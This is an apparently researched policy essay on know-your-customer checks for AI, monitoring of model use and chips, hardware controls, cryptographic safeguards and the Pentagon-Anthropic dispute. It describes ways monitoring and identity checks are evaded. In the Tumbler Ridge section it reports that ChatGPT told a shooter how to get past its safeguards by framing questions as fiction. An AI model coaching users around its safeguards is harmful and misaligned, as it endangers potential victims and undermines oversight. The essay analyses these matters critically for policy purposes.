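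Some companies and organisations that commented on an earlier version of the rule expected capable attackers to evade the identity checks. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supports the rule's goal but argues that its measures would be ineffective. The rule has apparently never taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, lists it as proposed and not enacted, and no final version seems to have followed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the reports on AI training.

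#### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give the Commerce Department clearer authority over rented chips. The bill was still awaiting a Senate vote on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). It would let the department decide which customers and products to cover, and would not itself require identity checks.

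The House and Senate versions differ in how much power they could concentrate. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that the Senate version covers only computing infrastructure rented by customers linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The House version appears to cover finished software too, which could give the department clear authority over who may use American AI models. IAPS recommends extending the Senate version to managed services for training AI, because customers can use them to train a model without renting the chips directly. But it warns that a very broad law could give the executive branch sweeping power over ordinary software.

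IAPS calculates that the computing power China reportedly rents could increase its access to advanced AI compute by about 60% in 2026. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes a separate bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

#### Customer checks through chip licences

The Commerce Department has meanwhile required customer checks without the new law. In January 2026, it made these checks a condition for considering exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), the exporter must certify that the Chinese buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The exporter must also list for the department any remote users with links to China, Russia or any of six other places.

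The November 2026 chip rule extends such checks to data centres in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre's use of advanced chips now requires a licence if it provides "significant" compute to a company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The department controls the chip's use, so it doesn't have to treat remote access as an export. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, now has to find out who ultimately owns its larger customers, which is a form of KYC.

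### Using a model

Anthropic's identity checks apply to individuals as well as companies. The company began them in April 2026, saying they would help it prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* links the checks to growing abuse by cybercriminals. Anthropic's notice doesn't list the capabilities that trigger a check, so users may not know in advance when they will have to identify themselves.

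The checks could make a ban harder to evade, because a banned user can get a new email address more easily than a new passport. Users who fail verification can try again or contact Anthropic, and anyone who loses an account can appeal, although Anthropic decides the appeal itself.

Persona holds the ID images and selfies. Anthropic doesn't keep copies, but it can view the records through Persona's system, for instance during an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on them and shares them with other parties only when a valid legal process requires it. In another version of the notice, Anthropic adds that Persona may use the data to improve its own fraud prevention and must delete it within set limits. The privacy policy quoted in Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* says the data can include the ID number and date of birth on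 a document.

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 meant that a provider needed to know its users' nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for evaluating users' nationality. Anthropic's existing checks accept a driver's licence, which generally doesn't show whether the holder is a citizen. To comply with a similar order without shutting down its service, a company would have to examine passports or other proof of citizenship from a large number of people who had given no cause for suspicion.

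### How the same check can change sign

Suppose a provider has verified the name, nationality and profession of every user. The police warn it that one customer is trying to make a biological weapon. The provider closes that person's account and rejects any new application with the same identity, while everyone else keeps access. Without the checks, the suspect could return under a false name, and a worried enough government might order the provider to withdraw the model from everyone.

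A month later, an official tells the provider to cut off all citizens of a country with which the government is having a trade dispute. The official might instead name all journalists, or a single academic who has criticised the government. The provider can carry out any of these instructions with the same database and no new technology, and the excluded people may never learn why they lost access.

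The June order suggests how much it could matter whether a company knows its users' nationalities. Because Anthropic had to cut off Americans along with foreigners, many influential Americans had a reason to object, and the government soon withdrew the order. If Anthropic had already known everyone's nationality, the order would have affected only foreigners and might have lasted longer. This is only a plausible guess, because the government had other reasons to settle. But excluding a group is politically easier when no one else loses access, which helps against terrorists but also endangers unpopular minorities.

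### What banking shows

KYC is costly for banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services. It also covers much more than checking identities, including monitoring transactions and reporting suspicious ones.

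The rules appear to intercept very little criminal money. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimates that they affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost more than a hundred times as much as the authorities recover. Combined with the worldwide estimate of compliance costs, that ratio implies that authorities recover less than $3 billion a year. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimates in *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) that EU authorities confiscated a somewhat larger share, 1.1% of criminal profits, between 2010 and 2014. In 2023, Europol still put the share below 2%.

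Nobody knows how much criminal money there is, so these percentages are rough. They also leave out the crimes that the rules deter and those that bank records help to solve. Even so, the percentages are low enough to make it doubtful that identity checks will reliably stop determined criminals.

#### Lawful customers who lose their banks

If checking a customer costs more than the customer brings in, a bank has a reason to close the account even when it suspects no crime. The US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) found that profitability was the main factor in such decisions. Charities working in dangerous countries are among those affected. The Charity & Security Network's *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017) reported that two-thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with financial services. Delayed transfers and extra fees were much more common than closed accounts,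 which affected about 6%.

An AI provider could face a similar choice. It might refuse a small laboratory in a country that officials consider risky because investigating the laboratory would cost more than the expected revenue. A large penalty for accepting the wrong customer could have the same effect as a government instruction to discriminate.

#### Governments that use the rules against critics

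Governments have also used financial-crime powers against lawful organisations. In 2020, Serbia's anti-money-laundering office asked banks for the records of 37 organisations and 20 individuals, including investigative journalists and human rights groups. Later that year, Nigeria's central bank obtained a court order freezing accounts linked to protests against police violence, arguing that the money might be financing terrorism. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards for combating financial crime, acknowledged in a 2021 review that countries had misapplied those standards to nonprofit organisations.

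Democracies can do this too. In February 2022, while truckers were blocking roads in protest, Canada's government used emergency powers to have banks freeze about 280 accounts without needing a court order for each one. In 2024, nearly two years after the banks had unfrozen the accounts, a federal judge ruled that the government had acted unreasonably in invoking those powers. Unlike the Serbian journalists, some of the protesters were breaking the law, but the case shows how quickly a government can act against individuals through their banks.

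The information KYC rules require can also change after banks have set up the system to collect it. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a US proposal from November to change what banks collect about the owners of business customers. One change concerns immigration status, although the original requirement was meant to make it harder to hide money behind companies.

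#### Where the comparison with AI fails

Know-your-customer rules may work better for compute than for banking because large training runs are hard to disguise. A money launderer can easily split a payment into many small ones. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and customers responded by making smaller deposits, so Congress made such splitting a crime. But a developer who splits a training run between several cloud companies loses the fast connections between chips that training needs. Very few customers rent compute on that scale, so officials could investigate each one.

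Using a model is more like moving money, because an attacker can divide a project into innocent-looking questions and spread them across several accounts or companies. The AI provider's task is harder in one respect, because catching a small share of attackers may achieve little if a single undetected one can cause a catastrophe. But the provider can also read the questions, so it doesn't have to rely on identity checks alone.

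Losing access to one AI company is usually less serious today than losing a bank account, because people can often switch to another provider or an open model. Attackers can often switch too, so exclusion is less effective against them. This could change if people came to need advanced AI for work or public services and all the leading providers shared the same list of excluded customers.

### Can KYC expose fewer people?

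#### Thresholds

A high compute threshold exempts students, small companies and most dissidents from identity checks. A court can't make a cloud company hand over passport details it never collected, although the company usually has an email address and payment details. The same threshold also exempts small criminal groups. A lower one would catch more of them but also require many more innocent people to identify themselves. Egan and Heim expect that the threshold may have to fall anyway as training becomes more efficient.

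Customers could also stay below a threshold by ordering from several companies. Egan and Heim suggest that the companies compare their customer lists using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals which customers two lists share without revealing the others. This would protect most customers' privacy, but it would miss someone who set up a different shell company for each order, because it only matches customers who appear under the same identity on both lists.

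Egan and Heim hoped that a law taking effect in 2024 would reduce this problem by making companies registered in the United States report their real owners to the Treasury. But in March 2025, the Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement. A cloud company can still ask who owns its customers, but it can't check the answers against a complete government register.

#### Credentials that prove one fact

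A cryptographic credential lets people prove something about themselves without showing a document. An issuer, such as a passport office, checks a person's identity once and digitally signs a set of facts about them. The person's phone can then produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the provider that the issuer has signed the relevant fact, such as that the person is over 18, but reveals nothing else. The provider doesn't need to contact the issuer, so the issuer doesn't learn which service the person is using.

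The phone can also create a tag that makes bans effective without revealing a name. A simple version is *t* = *H*(*s*, *v*), where *s* is a secret number tied to the credential, *v* is the name of the service, and *H* is a function that is practically impossible to reverse. A person always has the same tag at a given service, so someone who has been banned can't open another account there. Each service gets a different tag, so companies can't use the tags to track people across services. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose credentials with similar properties in *Personhood Credentials*, mainly to distinguish people from AI systems online.

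These credentials reduce what a court can obtain from the provider, but they don't make the user anonymous. The provider may still have a payment card number or an internet address that leads to the person. A few proved facts can also identify someone, for example if only one virologist in a small country uses the service. If the police seize a suspect's phone and extract *s*, they can calculate the tag and find the account.

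Credentials also protect individuals much better than groups. A provider that can't learn users' names will find it hard to exclude a particular critic. But a credential can prove citizenship or a profession as easily as age, so a government could require everyone to prove that they are American before using a model. People might object to this less than to handing over their passports, because the proof is easy to give and reveals little else. The issuer would also control who can use these services, since it could refuse or cancel the credential that people need for all of them.

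Anthropic's identity checks don't currently accept digital IDs, including mobile driver's licences, although some of these already let holders share only selected facts. Its age checks come closer to this kind of selective sharing. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, users whom its systems suspect of being under 18 can prove their age through another company, Yoti. This limits what Anthropic learns about them, but they still have to trust Yoti with whatever they use as proof.

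#### Separating identities from accounts

A provider can have another company store identity documents so that no single database contains both a person's passport and records of their use of the model. This limits the damage from one theft but creates another target for thieves. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the ID photographs of about 70,000 users.

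Persona holds the identity records, but Anthropic sets the rules for how long they are kept and can look at them when it needs to. A court could therefore order Anthropic alone to connect an identity with an account. A stricter arrangement would give Anthropic only a random number and the result of the check, with no way to look up the person. A court would then have to order both companies to produce their records, which would take more effort but reveal the same connection.

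The companies could prevent this by destroying the link after each check, but then they could not tell the police who had used an account to plan an attack. They could still enforce bans with a tag like the one described above. This would suit a provider that mainly wants to keep known offenders out, but not one that wants to help catch offenders afterwards.

#### Attackers who evade the checks

None of these measures stops an attacker from borrowing, buying or stealing a verified account. Credentials may make this harder to detect, because the provider has less information about who is using one. A live selfie when the account is opened helps against stolen documents, but not against an accomplice who passes the check and then hands over the account. Repeating the selfie would catch some of these accomplices, but it would also require collecting more images from everyone else.

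Know-your-customer rules might deter the people Amodei worries about most, who want to commit mass violence but have little ability to do it. Someone who needs an AI's help to make a weapon may also be careless about hiding their identity, or unwilling to attach their name to the attempt. But buying a verified account takes much less skill than making a biological weapon, and downloading an open model requires no account. Identity checks on a closed model therefore protect against misuse mainly while that model can do something dangerous that no open model can.

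## What else can monitoring of AI use and chips be used for?

Identity checks only establish who a provider's customers are. Monitoring can also show how an account is used, even when it is borrowed or stolen. It can cover people's conversations with a model, the work a data centre runs, or the location of the chips. A company or government that keeps records to catch criminals can later use them for other purposes, such as protecting a business or finding a dissident.

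| Layer | Typical record | Who sees it | Misuse it can detect | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model use | Requests, answers and account details | The developer, and police or courts that obtain the records | Hacking, fraud, plans for violence | Health, beliefs, work, political plans |
| Data centre | Chips and hours used, sometimes the software running | The cloud company, and a regulator under some proposals | Secret training of a large model | Research and business plans |
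| Chip location | The country or site where each chip is | The chip designer, the exporter or a government | Smuggling | Who has computing power, and where |

### What people ask a model

When a closed model's filters flag a conversation, the developer's staff can read it and decide whether to call the police. In 2025, Anthropic's policy let it keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their filter scores for up to seven years. A developer can't monitor conversations with an open model that someone runs privately, which is why Gladstein's dissident would want one.

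Monitoring does catch serious misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and extort them. In November 2025, the company reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets, with the model doing 80–90% of the work. OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 abusive networks since February 2024, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025). But both attacks Anthropic described were under way before the company noticed them, so monitoring limited the harm without preventing it. The companies also choose what to publish, and outsiders can't tell how much misuse the monitoring missed.

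Monitoring can expose abuse by governments too. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to keep notes on a campaign to intimidate Chinese dissidents abroad.

The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training their own models on more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, collected through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic had security reasons to stop this distillation, but it was also protecting its lead over competitors. A developer can use the same filters and account records to catch an extortionist, protect security, and hold off competitors.

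#### Requests from governments and courts

Governments can ask AI companies for records of how people use AI. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI reported receiving about 120 government requests for account information and fewer than 30 for the content of conversations. Google, whose services people have used for much longer, receives several hundred thousand requests for user data a year. One request can cover many accounts. Requests for chatbot records may grow as police get used to asking for them.

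In 2025, American investigators obtained what Forbes described as the first known warrant for OpenAI to identify a user from prompts. A suspect in a child abuse case had told an undercover agent about two harmless requests he had made to ChatGPT, and the investigators wanted to use them to find out who he was. This was a reasonable use of the records, but a government could use the same method to find out who drafted an anonymous leaflet with ChatGPT.

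Private parties can also obtain records of AI use through lawsuits. In a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times and other publishers, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had nothing to do with the dispute.

### Reporting users to the police

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over concerning behaviour but had not told the police, according to The Canadian Press's 2026 report *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*. Global News reports that the company had not identified "credible or imminent planning" for violence at the time.

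After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had changed its criteria and would now refer the same account to the police. It also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact. Sam Altman apologised in April for not reporting the account.

An earlier report to police might not have prevented the killings. Police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns and later returned them. Mother Jones has reported that ChatGPT described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised the shooter to get past its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. If that is accurate, it might have helped if ChatGPT had been better at refusing, even if no one had reported her.

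Several victims and their families have sued OpenAI. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered the company to produce documents about its policies and the shooter's interactions with its products. In October, OpenAI asked a court to review the order. Until someone independent sees those records, the public can't judge whether the company's decision in 2025 was reasonable.

#### What Canada's bill would require

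The Canadian Press' 2026 article *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* says that British Columbia's attorney general wants to amend the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, but that the federal government has instead proposed Bill C-34. The bill would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and prepare for crises involving suicide or violence. It was not yet law at the end of September.

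Accounts of Canada's Bill C-34 differ on whether companies would have to report dangerous users. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) says companies would have to disclose their criteria and processes for notifying the police. Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots* also describes a duty to be open about reporting thresholds. The Epoch Times' opinion piece *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* reads section 51 as requiring companies to interrupt conversations about serious violence or self-harm and make referrals, which it argues would force them to monitor everything.

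Requiring an AI company to disclose its criteria for calling the police would let the public see when it does so. But if the company were required to report dangerous users, and could be fined for missing a killer but not for a needless report, it would have a reason to call the police whenever it was in doubt. Banks facing a similar imbalance close the accounts of lawful customers.

#### Why most alarms would be false

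Very few people plan killings, so even an accurate filter would mostly flag innocent users. Suppose a service has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning a killing. A filter that flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else would flag 900 planners and about a million innocent people. Human reviewers could clear most of the innocent people, but only by reading their conversations.

Many of those conversations would be painful and private. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Its policy at the time was not to refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

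People may also stop asking questions if they expect someone to read them. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American online surveillance in 2013. Looking up terrorism in an encyclopaedia is legal, and most of those readers were presumably students, journalists or curious people. If an AI provider reported more users to the police, it could discourage similar people from asking legitimate questions, and discourage others from asking a chatbot for help with violent thoughts.

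### What a data centre runs

Cloud companies usually can't see what their customers' software does. Attestation, a chip's signed proof of what it is running, can give them some of that information.

The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip. When software loads, the chip computes a short fingerprint of it, *h* = *H*(software), where *H* is a function whose output changes completely if anyone alters the code. An inspector sends the chip a random number *n*, and the chip signs *h* and *n* together and sends them back. The signature shows that the answer came from a genuine chip and, because it covers *n*, that the answer is not a copy of an earlier one. The inspector can then compare *h* with the fingerprints of approved programs.

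Attestation confirms which program is running without exposing the customer's data. But a program that runs GLM-5.3 has the same fingerprint whether the model is repairing software or attacking it, so attestation alone can't distinguish a defender from a criminal.

In 2025, Petrie and colleagues proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a design that would also let chips enforce rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip does. Many chips could combine their results to certify that a training run used less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the model. The rules could change, and anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments could have the power to set them.

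Making this work for the largest models may be the hardest part. Most existing systems for running protected code use ordinary processors (CPUs), but graphics chips ran DeepSeek models about 12 times as fast on average in tests that Gomes cites. Gomes acknowledges that verifying the total computing behind a large training run is still a research problem. Older chips without the new hardware would remain in use for years.

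Like other compute controls, attestation and FlexHEG are better suited to finding secret large-scale training than to finding small groups. If inspectors kept full logs instead of checking a single limit, they would also learn what every laboratory was working on. An official could pass that information to a favoured company, or use it to find a project worth taking over.

### Where a chip is

Knowing where a chip is reveals much less than knowing what it runs. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after *t* milliseconds means that the chip is at most 100*t* kilometres of cable away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Shanghai.

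According to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, location checks that time a chip's reply are much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, because a smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away but can't speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, finds ping-based checks affordable, though not cheap. They would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs. But the report warns that the checks have significant shortcomings, which have received too little attention. It recommends adding physical inspections and having a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

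A chip can be in a permitted country and still be used by a customer that export controls are meant to block. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might run ordinary cloud services for an American company or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore treats location, user and use as separate things to verify. Checking the user and use as well as the location closes gaps in export controls, but also gives the inspector more information about lawful customers.

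#### The Chip Security Act

The proposed US Chip Security Act would require location or similar checks on advanced AI chips sent abroad. A House committee approved it in March 2026 (CBO, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). The act is part of the annual defence bill (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The bill's text, released on 8 December, would place new duties on businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Congress had not passed the bill as of 9 December.

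How much the US government would learn depends on the wording. The June version, in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), lets companies use on-site audits, statements from trusted operators, ping-based checks or other reliable methods. It exempts chips inside the United States, but it lets the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad and require companies in the supply chain to provide that information.

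A government could use the record the act permits to trace smuggled chips, but also to see which foreign companies were gaining computing power and which most depended on American permission. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, calls fears of government surveillance unfounded because location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of smuggling or tampering, but the June text doesn't guarantee this.

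The June text also says that nothing in it directs the department to require a "kill switch", which would disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip working where it is not allowed. But it does not ban the department from requiring either. Within two years, officials would have to study further security measures, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and the department could later make some of them compulsory.

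#### Nvidia's objection to built-in switches

Nvidia opposes building such controls into chips. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (August 2025), its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a permanent remote control would be a flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake on a customer's car. Nvidia also had sales in China to protect. Days earlier, Chinese officials had summoned the company to answer questions about possible backdoors in its H20 chips.

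The objection applies more to some kinds of tracking than others. Reber accepted monitoring software that the owner knows about and chooses to use. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's trade association called the act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, said Nvidia's own staff had told him they could do it.

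Since 30 November, Nvidia has required newer cloud companies outside the United States to run its tracking software, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. The software covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location partly from how long signals take to travel. Even without the act, Nvidia can see where many of its customers' chips are. The software is much easier to remove than a built-in switch, but a cloud company that needs more chips may struggle to refuse it.

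FlexHEG's designers would address Reber's concern about backdoors differently. They would publish the design so that anyone could look for hidden controls, and they want the hardware to resist tampering even by governments. The chip's owner could set the rules alone, or the rules could require the agreement of several governments. This is a good answer to the fear of a secret backdoor if the hardware is as secure as its designers hope, but whoever holds the keys could still misuse the controls that are publicly known.

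### Whether hardware controls could replace limits on access

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants hardware controls to replace restrictions on open models. Gomes argues that restrictions push people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored tools, and make poorer countries more dependent on a few companies. In a 2024 study that Gomes cites, only 30 countries had cloud data centres with graphics chips, so many others rely on models that someone else has trained. If chips could enforce a few safety rules, governments could let model weights spread freely.

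The strongest evidence that controls drive activity out of sight concerns chips. By December 2025, American authorities had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. The survey is weak evidence about government restrictions on open models, because those employees were getting round their employers' rules.

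Gomes proposes three initial rules for the new hardware:

- Chips would produce a signed record of any training run above a set size.
- The most capable models would run only as registered copies on approved hardware.
- Chips would check in with an oversight body periodically and lose some of their abilities if they failed to.

Gomes writes that these rules would not restrict what people build or how they deploy it, but that is true of only the first of the three. If the strongest models only ran as registered copies, people could no longer download, copy and run them freely. And if a chip loses abilities when it doesn't check in, the oversight body has power over the chip's owner.

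The first rule would also miss a danger that Gomes describes elsewhere in the paper. Researchers removed a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20, and a record of large training runs would not include that. Gomes suggests limiting how much computing unapproved work can use, but a small model on an ordinary computer would escape such a limit, and so might a single cyberattack run on a larger machine. The hardware rules are therefore a plausible substitute for restrictions meant to prevent secret large-scale AI projects, but a poor one for restrictions meant to stop a few terrorists. Gomes accepts that no single layer of protection is enough.

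#### Conditions for avoiding a new dependence

Gomes recognises that hardware controls could also help governments repress people or companies shut out competitors. No single government, company or regulator should be able to slow down a chip, revoke its licence or limit where it works, so several parties would have to sign each order cryptographically. Permanent logs would record every decision for independent auditors, and the rules would expire unless renewed. Civil society groups would have seats in the oversight system and a right to challenge decisions.

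These conditions would not be enough if everyone still had to buy the controls from one supplier. Gomes therefore wants open standards for attestation and verification, so that different manufacturers can make compatible hardware. Regional bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur could verify compliance themselves instead of leaving that to rich countries.

Gomes would let companies patent their security processors for a limited time, as drug companies patent medicines, and this could weaken the protection. An open standard helps less while one company holds the patent on the only design that works well. Nvidia's and TSMC's dominance of the chip industry would make such a monopoly more likely, and Gomes admits that hardware controls move the industry's concentration elsewhere without ending it.

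The order in which these protections arrive also matters. The United States could require controls on exported chips through an ordinary law, while the multilateral signing system would need a long negotiation, so the US controls could come first. The US government would then have to give up some of its sole control to join the multilateral system. Setting up the multilateral system first would avoid this.

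### Who has gained from surveillance

Research on earlier surveillance technology suggests that it can help governments stay in power. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja et al., 2023) studied facial recognition in China using almost 3 million government contracts and more than 9,000 incidents of unrest. Local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area. Bad weather usually keeps protesters at home, so the researchers compared how much unrest increased in good weather. It increased less in places that had already bought more of the technology.

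The contracts gave the government a tool for controlling protest. They also gave the companies that won them money and data for better products. Those companies produced about 49% more software in the following two years, including products for commercial customers.

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman report that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese facial recognition, especially in years of unrest. These imports coincided with a decline in the quality of the countries' institutions. But governments that were already becoming more repressive may have been more likely to buy the technology, so the study doesn't establish that the imports caused the decline.

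Anita Gohdes found in *Repression in the Digital Age* (2024) that during Syria's civil war, the government's killings were more targeted where people had internet access and more indiscriminate where the government had cut off access. One explanation is that online information helped the government identify particular opponents.

This evidence comes mostly from autocracies and concerns cameras and internet access, not conversations with AI. It shows that surveillance can strengthen a government that wants to suppress opposition, but not that every government with the same records will use them that way. Conversations with AI might reveal more than camera footage, because people explain their plans and worries in them. Language models also make it cheap to read all of these conversations. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies,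 whose users had asked ChatGPT to help design systems for monitoring social media.

### How little a check can reveal

Monitoring systems designed to detect the same danger can disclose very different amounts of information. The least intrusive systems report only whether a rule was followed, others provide a summary, and the most intrusive disclose the full record.

| Layer | Yes-or-no answer | Summary | Full record |
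|---|---|---|---|
| Model use | Did the filter block this request? | How common each kind of attack is among all users | Conversations linked to named accounts |
| Data centre | Did this training run stay below the limit? | Total computing used by each customer | Code, data and activity logs |
| Chip location | Is this chip in a permitted country? | Number of chips in each country | Each chip's location and user over time |

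A yes-or-no answer works well when officials can state the rule precisely in advance. Enforcing a treaty that limits training runs only requires knowing whether each run stayed below the limit. Export officials only need to know whether a chip is where it should be, and need more information only if it isn't. The June version of the Chip Security Act permits a permanent list of every chip's user, which is more than the location check requires.

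Conversations are harder to monitor, because no precise rule separates a novelist's questions about poison from a murderer's. A filter can refuse to answer both people without reporting either, which protects their privacy but blocks the novelist's legitimate use. If the aim is to warn the police, someone eventually has to read the conversation.

Summaries of conversations can help companies notice new kinds of abuse. Anthropic's Clio system, introduced in 2024, groups similar conversations and describes each group without showing analysts the individual conversations. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam. A summary can direct reviewers to a suspicious pattern so that they read fewer innocent people's conversations, but it will probably miss a lone attacker whose requests resemble nobody else's. It also protects users' privacy only from the people who see the summary,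 because the company still has the original conversations.

Even a yes-or-no check can be used to exclude people, as identity checks can. If chips work only in permitted countries, an official can disable all the chips in one country by removing that country from the list, without knowing who owns them or what they run.

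## Can legal and technical limits keep the controller in check?

Restricting what a controller learns does little to limit the orders it can give. Another option is to keep a policy against misuse but bind whoever runs it to rules that someone else can enforce. The table lists the main safeguards.

| Safeguard | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Anyone can compare a decision with the rule | A vague rule fits almost any decision |
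| Notice with reasons | People who lose access learn why and can respond | The controller can hide its real reason |
| Review by courts | A judge can cancel the decision | Courts are slow and often defer to the government on security |
| Expiry dates | A power or order lapses unless someone renews it | Renewal can become routine |
| Approval by several parties | Nobody can act alone | The parties may answer to the same person |
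| Records of insiders' own use | Auditors can see what the controller did with the AI | A secret copy of the model leaves no record |
| Guaranteed access for legislatures, courts and rivals | Those who check the controller have comparable AI | Thieves have more copies to target |

### Building safeguards into software

Engineers can enforce some of these rules with cryptography. To require several approvals, a developer can encrypt a model's weights and split the key among *n* people so that any *k* of them can recover it. In Adi Shamir's 1979 method, the key is the point where a random curve crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets a different point on the curve. If *k* is 2, the curve is a straight line. Any two people can draw the line and find the key, but one person alone learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. For larger *k*,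 the curve is a polynomial of degree *k* − 1.

Suppose any three of five keyholders can unlock a model, and each has an independent 10% chance of going along with an abuse of power. The chance that at least three would do so is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single keyholder. But if one president appoints all five, their choices aren't independent, and the risk could be close to 10%. The protection also ends if somebody copies the weights while the model is unlocked.

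Cryptography can also make records hard to falsify. Each new log entry *e*ᵢ can be stored with a fingerprint of itself and everything before it, *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ), where *H* is the kind of function attestation uses to fingerprint software. If the controller has to publish the latest fingerprint every day, it can't quietly rewrite an old entry, because the later fingerprints would no longer match the published ones. It could still leave an entry out, so the log is guaranteed to be complete only if the model can't run without writing to it.

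### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute over military use of Claude shows how these safeguards might work against a government. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. In a statement on 26 February, Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons. He also warned that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

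The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of military work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out similar uses, but accepted the principle of use for all lawful purposes.

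Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the Pentagon had issued its designations under two different laws. A judge in California soon suspended one designation. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other while it considered the case.

The courts also reached different final decisions. In August, the California court found that the designation before it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals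 court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

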